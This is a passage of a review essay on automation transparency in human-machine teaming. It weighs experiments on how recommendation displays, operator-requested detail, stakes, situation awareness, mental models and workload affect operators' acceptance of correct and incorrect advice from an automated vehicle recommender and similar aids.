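
Participants judged the information better without recommendations, as the attention account predicts, but only by one percentage point, or less than one mission in a block of 60. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Both scores were high compared with the score of about two-thirds that someone would have got by always answering "accurate". Participants had to answer after every mission and got feedback on the answer, which probably gave them all a reason to read the bars. The experiment may therefore understate how much a recommendation discourages reading when nobody asks about the information.

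The closer reading did not produce better choices. Gegoff and colleagues had expected the extra information to help more when there was no recommendation, but found no support for this. In planned comparisons, the extra information improved choices when participants also had recommendations and made no significant difference when they didn't. However, its effect did not differ significantly between the two blocks (p = 0.28), so these results don't show that the information works only alongside a recommendation.

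Without recommendations, participants with the bars judged the information correctly on 94% of missions but chose the right vehicle on only 86%, so on at least 8% of missions they judged the information correctly and still chose the wrong vehicle. With recommendations, the same subtraction gives at least 2%. Both figures are minimums, and the true figures could be closer together. One possible reason for the difference is that a recommendation combines the three scores according to their weights. People without one have to do this themselves, and can make mistakes even after reading everything carefully.

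In the same experiment, participants with the high display made correct decisions in an average of 15.7 seconds, compared with 19.9 seconds for those with the medium display, and judged the accuracy of the information about equally well. To check a final score, an operator with the medium display has to recalculate it from the map, while one with the high display can match symbols and amounts. The high display showed more information but took less work to check, so the amount of information is a poor measure of the effort needed to check it.

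### Should aids give evidence and leave out the recommendation?

Some researchers argue that recommendations make people feel less in charge of a decision and encourage them to rely too heavily on the system. They would have the system present evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. They hope, as Gegoff and colleagues explain, that people who have to reach their own answer will value the evidence more and examine it more closely.

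These results count against removing the recommendation from an aid like this one. Participants chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with the recommendation and 85% without it, and they decided about a second faster with it. Removing it improved scrutiny slightly, but not enough to make up for the loss of accuracy and speed.

The result is weaker as evidence against the proposal in general. The recommendations were right on 82.5% of missions, and losing them would have mattered less if the aid had been less reliable. The bars also came close to being a recommendation, because on a mission where fuel counts for 80%, the vehicle with the shorter fuel bar is obviously the one the system favours. The bars contained the same mistakes that led the system to recommend the wrong vehicle, so participants without recommendations were still working from the aid's conclusions about each capability.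 A fairer test would provide evidence that didn't depend on the aid's calculations.

Overall accuracy can also hide the benefit that supporters of the proposal most want, which is better decisions on missions where the aid is wrong. Those missions made up fewer than a fifth of the total, so people could do better on them without a recommendation and still do worse overall.

### Letting operators ask for the details

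If people process information more thoroughly when they value it, information they have asked for should be especially effective. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their two new experiments. In some blocks, participants could choose between the low-transparency and high-transparency displays on each mission.

In the first experiment, 73 participants previewed each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty, and then chose a display. They chose high transparency on 39% of missions. Participants who used both displays gave an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10 to the missions for which they chose high transparency, and 3.9 to the others. In the second experiment, 88 participants started each mission with low transparency and could switch to high transparency at any time with one click. They switched on 43% of missions.

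Individuals varied widely around these averages. In the second experiment, 21 participants never asked for the details and 12 asked every time. Asking caused no delay or significant clutter, so the only drawback left was the effort of reading. Tatasciore and colleagues had left out delay and clutter because people in a pilot study were already reluctant to ask.

Neither experiment found that choosing the display made participants better at telling good advice from bad. Hit rates were higher when participants could choose than when transparency was always low, but they were also higher when transparency was always high. The results therefore did not support the prediction that people would benefit more from information they had asked for, at least for these novices.

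It's harder to tell whether people asked too rarely. Comparing the missions where they asked with those where they didn't would mislead, because they asked on the missions they found harder. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that participants may have misjudged the difficulty or their own ability, and propose giving operators a difficulty score for each mission.

A difficulty score would help only if difficulty predicts when the aid will be wrong. The mission in the rain example is one of the easier ones because fuel counts for 80%, but the recommendation is still wrong. An operator who checked the bar graph only on difficult missions would miss the error. Difficulty is more useful in other tasks. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment with collision problems in which the aid was less reliable on harder problems, and participants followed its advice less often on them.

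In an earlier experiment, people asked for information more often. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) studied a military planning task in which an agent recommended two plans for a group of uninhabited vehicles. The operator picked the better plan or answered that neither was suitable. In the on-demand version, operators could open the agent's observations of the situation, its inferences and its predictions in any order, while in the other version they had to go through them in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, operators with the on-demand version selected high transparency on 68% of trials.

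*Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, workshop proceedings from Madumal, Singh and colleagues (2018), includes a short account of the study, which had 36 students. The on-demand group responded about 15% faster and gave higher trust ratings. They chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 51% for the fixed-order group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The speed advantage is unsurprising because the fixed-order group had to step through everything. The comparison shows that people can skip some information without an obvious loss of accuracy. It doesn't show whether asking for information is better than having it all on the screen from the start, which Tatasciore's experiments tested.

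Vered's participants may have asked for information more often because their task was harder. They were right only about half the time, whereas Tatasciore's accepted about nine in ten of the correct recommendations. People who are struggling have more to gain from extra information. Vered's participants also started with no explanation, while Tatasciore's already had the table of weights.

Software developers, like students in a laboratory, can be reluctant to read details as they appear. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites research in which developers did little live monitoring of their coding agents and more often reviewed the work afterwards. This is a sensible way to save attention when mistakes can be fixed later, but an operator who has 30 seconds to send a vehicle can't leave the review until afterwards.

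### Raising the cost of a mistake

Raising the stakes is a direct way to make checking more valuable. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used financial incentives to make some decisions in a vehicle task riskier than others. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but each use cost them money, so using it was a clear sign that they thought a check was worth paying for.

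On high-risk missions, participants were more likely to pay for a check and to reject wrong advice. They also reported a higher workload. This is some of the best evidence for the attention account, because people checked more when checking was worth more, and they also made more correct rejections, which transparency itself often does not increase. Higher stakes may have made them more careful in other ways too, so the extra checks may not have caused the extra rejections.

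Greater transparency, by contrast, led participants to use the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. They also didn't take the extra time otherwise spent on high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit, which it would be if participants were using the display to do the same check without the extra work. But they may also have been checking less because the display looked convincing. Calculator use alone can't distinguish these explanations. Neither can an unchanged accuracy score, since better decisions on some missions could offset worse ones on others.

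Tatasciore and colleagues later used the same kind of incentive in the first of their self-selection experiments. It had no detectable effect on what people chose to see: participants asked for high transparency on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones (p = 0.10). They also did not use the advice more accurately when the risk was higher. The researchers thought it unlikely that participants had failed to feel the risk, because the instructions made clear that mistakes on high-risk missions carried a larger penalty.

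Part of the conflict may arise because a calculator gives the operator an independent answer, while the bar graph shows the aid's own calculation, including any mistakes. The operator has to compare the graph with the map to use it as a check. Someone worried about a serious mistake might reasonably spend the time on the map and leave the graph closed. If so, higher stakes could increase verification without increasing requests for transparency, and the self-selection experiment would have missed the increase because it counted only requests.

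### Who benefits

Some people may be better able than others to use the same display. Attention control capacity is a person's ability to stay focused on what matters to a task and disengage from distractions. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) examined whether this capacity affects how much people gain from transparency in the vehicle task. Participants received recommendations with no, medium or high transparency. Those with higher capacity used the advice more accurately when transparency was higher, while those with lower capacity did not benefit.

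Tatasciore and colleagues mention unpublished data consistent with this finding. They suggest the finding may help explain the weak benefit in their first self-selection experiment, where the random order of the two fixed displays made participants keep adjusting as the graph appeared and disappeared. That would be hardest for people who have difficulty redirecting their attention.

The finding fits the attention account, since information on the screen helped only some of the people who had it. But researchers can't assign attention control at random, and people who have more of it may differ in other ways, such as how much they can hold in mind. The result could also occur if everyone looked at the graph but only some could manage the calculations. Gegoff and colleagues used the same three levels of information and measured attention control in their 142 participants, but left the attention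 control results out of their paper. The two papers may therefore share participants, which would make their evidence less independent than it seems.

An average effect near zero could hide a benefit for some operators. Results from students also may not apply to a workforce selected and trained for demanding supervisory jobs.

### Why more information can make things worse

On the attention account, display clutter is a problem because every item on a screen competes with the others for the operator's attention. Suppose a designer adds a panel of projected outcomes next to the bar graph. SEEV predicts that the panel will draw looks if it changes often and seems relevant. The operator still has only 30 seconds, so some of those looks will replace looks at the map. The operator could then miss the rain because of the panel, even though it is accurate and useful.

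Splitting related information between two places also makes it harder to compare. To check the graph against the map, the operator has to remember what is in one while searching the other, and may lose track when there are several factors. If the display marked on the map which factors the aid had used, the operator could make the comparison in one place.

Some of the conflicting results on uncertainty fit this explanation. Operators made better decisions with Mercado's display, which used see-through wedges and icons to show uncertainty, so they could take it in while looking at something they were already using. Stowers's display added a statement to read, and it got lower usability scores. But the two studies used different tasks and measures, and neither team reported where participants looked.

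Other results don't fit the clutter explanation. Gegoff's high display had more symbols and numbers than the medium one, but participants worked faster with it and rated it more usable. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to its simple symbols, which they contrast with the complex graphics and written explanations in some other studies. Clutter is also an unlikely reason why one short line about a report's age cancelled the benefit in Wright's convoy task.

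Putting information close to the advice doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In the experiment with collision problems, *Transparent systems, opaque results* found no benefit from showing the aid's confidence alongside each recommendation.

Designers can reduce clutter by showing a summary first and the details on request. *From Review to Reuse* describes DiLLS, a system that shows software developers an AI agent's overall plan and progress and lets them open particular actions. This works only if people open the details that contain the error. When Tatasciore's participants could choose whether to open the details, they left them closed on more than half of their missions.

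## Mental models and situation awareness

An operator who reads the details still has to understand them. Understanding them could improve the operator's mental model, which is lasting knowledge of the aid, or their situation awareness, which concerns what is happening now. The National Academies committee describes mental models as general and fairly static, while people have to keep updating their situation awareness as events unfold.

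In the rain example, an operator with a good mental model knows before the mission starts that the Recommender sometimes leaves out factors on the map. An operator with good situation awareness notices, on this mission, that the rain symbol is missing from the bar graph. An operator can have one without the other. Someone who knows about the weakness may still run out of time and miss the rain, and someone who doesn't know about it may still spot the missing symbol.

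### What each explanation predicts

If the bar graph works by building a mental model, operators should keep some of the benefit after the graph disappears, and their knowledge should carry over to new cases. They will have seen over many missions that the Recommender leaves out factors, so they can search the map for factors that would change its answer. If the graph works only by supporting situation awareness, operators are reading the Recommender's current calculation off the screen, and the benefit should end when the graph disappears.

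| Change to the task | If the graph built a mental model | If the graph only supported awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The graph disappears | Some of the benefit remains | The benefit vanishes |
| The graph disappears and a new kind of factor appears on the map | Operators still check whether the factor changes the answer | Operators do no better than people who never had the graph |
| A software update makes the aid fail in a different way | Old knowledge may mislead operators | Operators can still catch any error they can see in the graph |

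Operators may also learn to read the graph faster. That skill lasts but helps only when the graph is shown, so if the benefit disappears when the graph is removed, that doesn't prove that operators learned nothing.

The second of Tatasciore and colleagues' self-selection experiments is a rough version of this test. The high-transparency display improved d′ only in the last of three blocks. By then, the participants using the low-transparency display had spent an earlier block with the high-transparency one. The gap between the displays was larger than in the first block. It should have been small if the earlier block had taught these participants how the Recommender fails, because they would have kept that knowledge when they switched displays. The result fits better with participants getting used to the graph than with their learning the Recommender's weaknesses, though the comparison includes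 few people.

The two kinds of understanding can also work together. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the perceptual cycle, an account in which a person's mental model creates expectations, the expectations guide where the person looks, and what the person finds revises the model. An operator who expects the Recommender to leave out factors would look at the map first and notice the rain sooner. In that case, a better mental model would improve the decision by improving awareness.

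### Stopping the task to ask questions

The best-known measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks participants questions such as where a vehicle is, why it is turning and how much fuel it will have left on arrival, then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. This avoids relying on people to rate their own awareness, since they may not know what they have missed.

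In *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) asked questions of this kind about the supply-carrying robot. Participants followed the robot and its squad along a route with obstacles. According to Bhaskara, the simulation paused during encounters with obstacles, and participants answered questions about the robot's status (Level 1 awareness), its reasoning (Level 2) and the outcomes it projected (Level 3). The simplest of the four displays showed the robot's status and goals. The second added its main motive, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

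The results differed by level:

- **Level 1:** Scores did not differ between the displays.
- **Level 2:** Participants scored higher when they saw predictions as well as the motive than when they saw the motive without predictions. No other difference was significant.
- **Level 3:** Participants scored higher with the predictions than with either of the two simpler displays. Again, no other difference was significant.

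Adding uncertainty information to the display brought no clear further gain. The experiment doesn't show that it damaged awareness either, because scores with this display did not differ significantly from scores with any other, including the highest-scoring one. Bhaskara nevertheless took the result as support for the idea that too much information can be bad. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* concludes more mildly that participants didn't need the extra detail for this task.

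Oddly, showing the robot's motive did not reliably improve Level 2 answers, which concerned its reasoning, compared with showing only its status. The improvement came when participants also saw predictions. Perhaps the expected arrival time helped them understand why a robot was trying to save time. The result could also be due to chance, since only one of the six possible pairs of the four displays differed. The effect was not large either, as the display accounted for about 6% of the variation in Level 2 scores (reported η² = 0.061).

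Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) report in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* that 60 participants, who were also watching for threats in a virtual environment, had greater awareness of the robot with the fuller displays, and that workload did not differ between displays. Each participant used all four displays in varying order, which makes the comparison more precise but could hide the effect of a lasting mental model. Someone who learned from a full display how the robot sets its priorities could use that knowledge later with a simple one, which would narrow the difference between the two displays' scores.

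### What the questions can miss

Stopping a task to ask questions can change how people do it. Participants who expect a question about the robot's motive have a reason to pay attention to that motive that they wouldn't have at work. In Selkowitz's experiment, the pauses came at obstacles, so participants may have learned when to prepare for questions.

Blanking the screens also turns the questions into a test of memory, and people don't need to memorise a fuel level they can look up at a glance. Some researchers hold that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, a view that Gao and colleagues call distributed situation awareness. On this view, an operator who can't recall the fuel level but knows where to find it may be working well.

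A more serious objection is that the scores may only measure whether participants read and remembered what was on the display. The robot's fuller displays included its expected resource use and arrival time, and the Level 3 questions were about projected outcomes. Participants with the simpler displays had to work out or guess what the others could read. Remembering a displayed prediction is a kind of awareness, but it doesn't show that a person can judge whether the prediction is sound. In the rain example, an operator could correctly report that the aid gave vehicle 1 a fuel score of 40 without realising that it should be 50.

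The simplest version of this objection is that the answers only repeated what was on the screen. If so, adding the motive should have raised Level 2 scores, but in Selkowitz's results it didn't do so reliably. The objection remains plausible for Level 3, where scores rose as soon as the predictions were added.

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking about something the display doesn't state, such as which factor the aid left out. Gegoff and colleagues asked a similar question, whether the system's information was accurate. Participants sometimes answered correctly but still chose the wrong vehicle.

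### The case for awareness as the central link

In Endsley's theory, people base their decisions on their awareness of the situation, and their actions then change the situation. A display should therefore improve decisions by improving awareness. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley agrees with the National Academies committee that live displays mainly support awareness, while explanations mainly build mental models. Her main evidence that awareness matters is her meta-analysis. The committee reports that she found 47 studies where awareness predicted performance, including some of military operations and aviation.

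The 47 studies support the link between awareness and performance, but they don't establish that transparency changes decisions by changing awareness. A skilled or well-rested operator may score highly on both without one causing the other. To test this, researchers would have to change a display, measure the change in awareness, and show that it accounts for the change in decisions. The early transparency experiments couldn't show this. Selkowitz's participants monitored a robot but didn't have to accept or reject a recommendation, and the experiments that included that decision didn't measure awareness.

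Evidence beyond Selkowitz's work also supports the first half of the link, from transparency to awareness. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which found that transparency increased users' situation awareness. But *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with 24 US Army aviators.

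The aviators worked on four simulated subtasks, with automation that could take over some of the work when a model of their workload triggered it. They used a transparent display, which showed the automation's state and rationale, in two of the four sessions and an opaque display in the other two. They showed better comprehension and projection with the opaque display (p = .005, η² = .29). They also understood the situation better when they could choose whether to hand over a task than when the system forced the change (η² = .58). Their awareness was best when they had both an opaque display and voluntary handovers.

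The conflict with Selkowitz's results may arise because awareness of the automation competes with awareness of everything else. Selkowitz's questions were about the robot, and so was the display. The aviators had to follow several tasks at once, and reading about the automation could take time away from those tasks. In the vehicle task, an operator who studies the bar graph closely may know more about the Recommender's calculation and less about the map. A single awareness score can hide this tradeoff, so researchers need to specify what people are supposed to be aware of.

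### Telling people how the aid works beforehand

Rebecca Pharmer, Christopher Wickens and Benjamin Clegg came closer to testing mental models in the first experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*. Before the task, they explained how an aid worked, so participants had to remember the explanation and apply it to each new problem.

The 72 undergraduates steered a simulated ship to avoid colliding with another ship. The aid, Caskade, gave advice 16 seconds into each scenario, and participants then had eight seconds to pause and choose a manoeuvre. They could turn left or right, by 15 or 30 degrees, but could not change speed. Of the 40 scenarios, 32 required a turn, and Caskade recommended the wrong direction on four of those. Participants knew Caskade was reliable but not perfect.

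Before starting, participants learned a simplified rule from the international collision regulations, which is to turn right and pass behind the other ship. They also learned that Caskade used three attributes: how far apart the ships would pass, how far the turn would take the ship off course, and whether the turn followed the rule. Caskade gave each direction a penalty between 0 and 1 for each attribute, added them up, and recommended the direction with the lower total. Participants did not know this formula.

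With made-up numbers, the calculation could go like this:

| Penalty for | Turning right | Turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Passing too close | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Straying off course | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Breaking the rule | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Caskade would recommend turning left, against the rule. Two participants could see the same words on the screen and respond differently because they know different things about the aid. One who assumes that Caskade doesn't account for the rule would probably see the recommendation as a mistake and turn right. One who knows that the total already includes the rule can infer that a left turn must be much better in other ways.

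Pharmer and colleagues compared their results with a 2020 experiment in which Caskade ignored the rule. Participants followed 72% of turn recommendations, compared with 66% in the earlier experiment. For left turns, where a better mental model should help most, the rate rose from 48% to 61%. Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 85% to 68%. If the explanation had only reassured people that Caskade was competent, acceptance of wrong advice should have risen.

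These gains may not be due only to the explanation. Pharmer and colleagues compared two separate experiments and did not randomly assign people to receive the explanation. Caskade had also changed to count the rule when making its recommendations, and participants' scores now included whether they followed the rule. Either change could have affected what people did.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the paper gives two sets of acceptance rates for the 2020 experiment. The rate for left turns is 48% in the results section but 63% in the introduction, and the overall rate is 66% in the discussion of the first experiment but 71% in the introduction. Compared with the introduction's rates, overall acceptance barely rose and acceptance of left turns fell slightly. The two sets may cover different scenarios, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

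The evidence on safety is contradictory as well. Ships passed about 61 pixels apart when participants followed Caskade's correct advice, compared with 32 when they rejected it. Pharmer and colleagues conclude from this, in discussing the first experiment, that greater acceptance made participants' manoeuvres safer. But in their general discussion they report that ships passed at equivalent distances in the old and new experiments, and that they had not confirmed the predicted improvement. They suggest that Caskade may have been only slightly better than a person working alone.

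Participants also did not become good at recognising Caskade's mistakes. They accepted 72% of its correct turn recommendations and 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. That figure is imprecise because each person received only four wrong recommendations, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Participants may have learned why Caskade sometimes breaks the rule without learning when its advice is wrong.

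The design still comes closer to testing mental models than an experiment with a live display would. Participants could not see the explanation during the task, so any effect it had must have come from what they remembered. The scenarios also varied, so participants had to apply the explanation to new problems. A stronger version would give everyone the same aid and explain it to a random half. It would also check what participants understood, for example by asking them to predict what Caskade would recommend in a new scenario and how likely it was to be wrong. Pharmer and colleagues' questionnaire covered trust, reliance and whether the aid seemed accurate and helpful, but did not test participants' knowledge of how it worked.

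### When to give the information

Researchers disagree about when to explain an aid. The National Academies committee describes some who expect live displays to become more important as AI systems learn and change, because people's mental models will go out of date. Others think that people in demanding military work will be too busy to evaluate a system as it operates, so they would provide the information beforehand, in training and briefings, or in reviews afterwards.

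Whether an explanation at the start or a live display is better depends partly on how often the system changes. Caskade used the same three attributes throughout, so an explanation at the start remained true. If an update removed the collision rule from its calculation, participants who remembered the explanation would accept left turns for a reason that no longer applied. A live display could reveal the change if it listed the attributes behind each recommendation and participants had time to read it.

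The two approaches can also support each other. Telling operators in a briefing that the Recommender often leaves out factors would give them a reason to compare the bar graph with the map. Without the graph, they would know about the weakness but would have to redo more of the calculation to find the error.

### Shared mental models

Team members have a shared mental model when they represent a situation in the same way, which lets them make the same simplifications and understand each other quickly. The operator and the Recommender both compare vehicles on three weighted capabilities, so a graph with bars for each capability makes sense to the operator. If the Recommender instead compared vehicles on hundreds of features learned from data, showing all its calculations would help very little.

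Gao and colleagues argue that transparency benefits a team because its members use a common mental model, and they criticise the SAT model for leaving this out. The criticism is hard to test. The National Academies committee notes that shared mental models are difficult to measure objectively, while awareness has well-developed measures. This may be one reason researchers have measured awareness even when their explanation depended on mental models.

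Complex surroundings can also limit what a team can share. Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, name three sources of difficulty:

- Time pressure leaves people less time to understand an explanation, although the machine can still work quickly.
- In unpredictable surroundings, a machine may foresee events that people can't, so its actions surprise them.
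- A large number of objects and possible actions requires a bigger mental model than a person can manage.

In each case, the machine has more information to display than the person can take in, so adding detail would make the problem worse.

Their example is a human driver who works with an automated navigator to visit a series of places. When there are only a few places, the navigator can give the exact position of each and the planned order of visits. When new places arrive too fast for the driver to keep up, the navigator could switch to a more abstract picture, which shows where the remaining places are most concentrated and gives the exact position of only the next one.

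Scali and Macredie think the switch could restore the driver's understanding if the driver has practised with both pictures and the navigator clearly signals the change. They accept that some information would be lost, and that a badly handled switch could leave the driver and navigator without a shared view of the situation. This was a proposal they had yet to test in experiments.

The proposal has a drawback for operators who have to check the machine's work. A more abstract display for the vehicle task might give each vehicle a single overall score. It would be quick to read, but in the rain example it would not show that a factor was missing. Gegoff's participants also decided faster when they could see the factors behind the final scores. A summary may be enough for a driver who simply follows the navigator, but a driver who has to judge the route needs to know where the places are.

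## Cognitive load: when more information helps and when it overwhelms

A detailed display gives the operator more to read, but it can also do calculations that the operator would otherwise do. On the cognitive-load account, whether the detail helps or overwhelms the operator depends on whether it lowers or raises workload, the mental demand of the task, on balance.

### Counting the steps

The rain example allows a rough comparison. Fuel is the deciding factor in that mission, so the operator needs only the fuel scores, but must check all four factors on the map to see which ones matter. Suppose each item read, each sum and each comparison counts as one step, and a bar with the symbols above it counts as one item.

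Without the graph, the operator reads four map symbols and two fuel scores, adds the effect of the rain, and compares the totals. That makes eight steps. If three factors changed the fuel scores, two more sums would bring the count to ten. With the graph, the count depends on how the operator uses it:

| What the operator does | One factor changes the fuel scores | Three factors change the fuel scores |
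|---|---|---|
| Calculates from the map, without the graph | 8 | 10 |
| Reads the green border and accepts Plan A | 1 | 1 |
| Matches the graph to the map (four symbols, two bars, one border) | 7 | 7 |
| Matches the graph to the map and also reads the table's three "better" marks | 10 | 10 |

Matching the graph to the map saves one step when one factor matters and three steps when three do. If the operator also reads the marks in the table, the fuller display adds two steps overall when one factor matters and makes no difference when three do. An operator who reads only the border saves the most steps but misses the rain. A lower workload can therefore mean either that checking has become easier or that the operator has stopped checking.

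The graph can only add work for an operator who used to accept Plan A without reading anything. The count also treats doing a sum as no harder than glancing, which probably understates how much work the graph saves. It covers only missions where the graph and map agree. When they don't, an operator who notices the missing rain still has to add it and compare the totals again.

The three-display experiment by Gegoff and colleagues shows the cost rising and then falling as the display gets fuller:

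| Display | Average time for a correct decision | Workload rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw task information only | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| Final scores added | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
| Final scores and the working behind them | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

The middle display costs the most because checking a final score means redoing the calculation behind it.

The comparison with the plainest display is less fair than the one between the other two displays. Only participants who saw bars had to judge the information's accuracy after each mission, and they may have spent some of the extra time and effort preparing for that question. Participants had a minute for each mission, twice the limit in most versions of the task, so the results show little about what happens when time is short.

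### What workload ratings measure

Most of these experiments measure workload with a questionnaire, usually the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which people fill out after a block of missions. They rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the full version, they also see all 15 possible pairs of items and choose the item in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Researchers multiply each rating by the number of times the person chose that item, add the results and divide by 15.

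The total can stay the same even when individual ratings change. Suppose an operator chose mental demand five times and frustration three times. A new display raises the mental demand rating by six points because there is more to read, and lowers the frustration rating by ten because the aid's choices make more sense. Mental demand adds 5 × 6 / 15 = 2 points to the total and frustration subtracts 3 × 10 / 15 = 2, so the total doesn't change.

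Total workload would also stay the same if the operator ignored the new information, or replaced one kind of work with another. In the calculator experiment by Loft and colleagues, participants paid for fewer checks when the system was more transparent. An operator who skips a check and spends the effort on reading could report the same workload as before. Researchers need data on decision times, accuracy or eye movements to tell these cases apart.

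Rating workload after every mission avoids relying on people's memory of a whole block. In their second self-selection experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants five seconds after each mission to rate their workload from 1 to 10. These single-number ratings can track changes from one mission to the next, but they can't show whether mental demand or frustration caused them.

The two methods gave different results on whether letting people choose their display increases workload. Participants reported more workload on the NASA-TLX when they could choose, even though that block was half as long as the comparison block. The ratings after each mission showed no reliable difference. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the questionnaire may not be the reason for the different results.

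Fallon, Blaha and colleagues, in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, propose measuring how efficiently a person processes information, so that the result doesn't depend on how hard the work felt. They demonstrated the method on data from one participant, which is too little to support any conclusion about transparency itself.

### Adding a second task or a deadline

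An operator with nothing else to do can read some extra information without much trouble. Bhaskara's review had recommended tests under heavier demands, and the Western Australian group ran two such tests with the vehicle task. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) gave participants other work to do at the same time, with no automated help for it. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants 25 seconds for each decision in one condition and 12 in the other.

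Participants used the advice less accurately with the shorter limit and caught fewer of the aid's mistakes. Twelve seconds is very little for this task. Gegoff's participants took almost 16 seconds on average to reach a correct decision with the fullest display, and they were free to take longer.

Tatasciore and colleagues summarise both experiments in the same way: transparency did not appear to reduce the harm done by the extra tasks or the time pressure. That does not mean that transparency was useless under pressure. Made-up values of d′, the measure of how well operators tell good advice from bad, show the difference:

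| Possible result | Plenty of time: low → high transparency | Little time: low → high transparency |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit disappears under pressure | 1.7 → 2.1 | 1.3 → 1.3 |
| The benefit survives | 1.7 → 2.1 | 1.3 → 1.7 |
| Transparency removes the cost of pressure | 1.7 → 2.1 | 1.3 → 2.1 |

If the benefit of transparency survives time pressure, the detailed display improves performance by 0.4 under either time limit, but time pressure still lowers performance by 0.4 with either display. If transparency removes the effect of time pressure, operators with the detailed display perform as well in a hurry as they do with plenty of time. A designer could use the display in a busy control room in the first case, but only the second would justify giving each operator more vehicles to supervise because of the display.

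The summary counts against removal in both experiments, but is consistent with either of the other results. For time pressure, the group's pooled analysis, which includes the experiment that varied decision time, narrows the possibilities slightly. In all four of the earlier experiments, d′ was higher with the high-transparency display. Participants in the decision-time experiment therefore benefited on average across the two time limits, though most of that benefit could have come from the longer limit.

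This is some evidence against the idea that transparency works mainly by saving effort, because saving effort should help most when people have the least to spare. One explanation is that hurried operators stop doing the check that the graph makes easier. Instead of matching the graph to the map, which takes seven steps by the step count, they would read the green border, which takes one. They would save work but catch fewer errors.

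### Aviators with a fifth thing to watch

Vogl and colleagues report that a transparent display increased workload among 24 Army aviators. In each ten-minute session, the aviators pressed buttons when lights came on, retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and kept two fuel tanks near a set level. When a computer model's estimate of their workload crossed a threshold, the automation either suggested taking over a task or took it over without the aviator's approval.

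The transparent display added a panel that showed the estimate and the thresholds, and let aviators adjust some of the automation's settings. With the opaque display, they saw only the switches for each task. The panel did not perform any part of the four tasks, so it added almost nothing but reading, and the cognitive-load account predicts a higher workload.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload (p = .002, η² = .35), and they recommend hiding transparency panels in demanding phases of flight. The result comes from a statistical combination of ten measures, including ratings, pupil size, heart activity and task scores. The ratings barely differed between the displays. Averaged over the two sessions with each display, the NASA-TLX score was 61.4 with the opaque display and 61.0 with the transparent one (p = .765). Aviators also gave ratings from 1 to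 10 every 30 seconds during the task, which averaged 5.2 with the opaque display and 5.3 with the transparent one (p = .563).

Only two of the ten measures differed reliably between the displays when the researchers tested them separately. Both measure performance, and both averages contradict the paper's conclusion:

| Measure (higher is better) | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
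| Efficiency at multitasking | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to the lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |

According to the paper's text, the transparent display made both worse. Perhaps someone mislabelled a column or reversed a sign, in which case the conclusion could still be right. Until the researchers clear this up, the study is poor evidence that transparency increases workload.

The same problem affects the study's finding that the opaque display gave better situation awareness. Average comprehension was higher with the opaque display (0.78 against 0.70), but average projection was much higher with the transparent one (0.63 against 0.29). This also weakens the case that the panel took attention away from everything else.

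### Putting a price on complexity

If detail has a cost, designers need a way to decide which details are worth it. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, take one from information theory. They study explanations of reward functions, which are the rules that determine how much an AI system gains from each situation it could be in. An explanation can list every situation separately or group similar ones together. Their method, the information bottleneck, chooses the grouping that gives the highest value of:

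I(Y;Z) − β · I(X;Z)

X stands for the features of the situation, Y for the reward, and Z for the simplified explanation. The explanation's complexity, I(X;Z), is the number of bits of information it keeps about the features. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The explanation's informativeness, I(Y;Z), is the number of bits it gives about the reward. The parameter β is the penalty on each bit of complexity. When β is low, the best explanation keeps almost every useful distinction. As β rises, it groups together situations with similar rewards.

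For example, suppose a robot collects samples from soil of four equally common colours. The chance that a patch contains a useful sample is 100% for red soil, 90% for orange, 10% for grey and 0% for white. An explanation could give the chance for each colour, or just group red and orange as rich and grey and white as poor.

| Explanation | Complexity | Informativeness | Value at β = 0.02 | Value at β = 0.3 | Value at β = 0.8 |
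|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four colours | 2 bits | 0.77 bits | **0.73** | 0.17 | −0.83 |
| Rich and poor | 1 bit | 0.71 bits | 0.69 | **0.41** | −0.09 |
| No explanation | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Grouping the colours halves the complexity and loses only about 0.05 bits of information about the reward. It is the best of the three unless β, the penalty on complexity, is very low or very high. A designer could set a low β for a user with time to study the system and a higher one for a user in a hurry.

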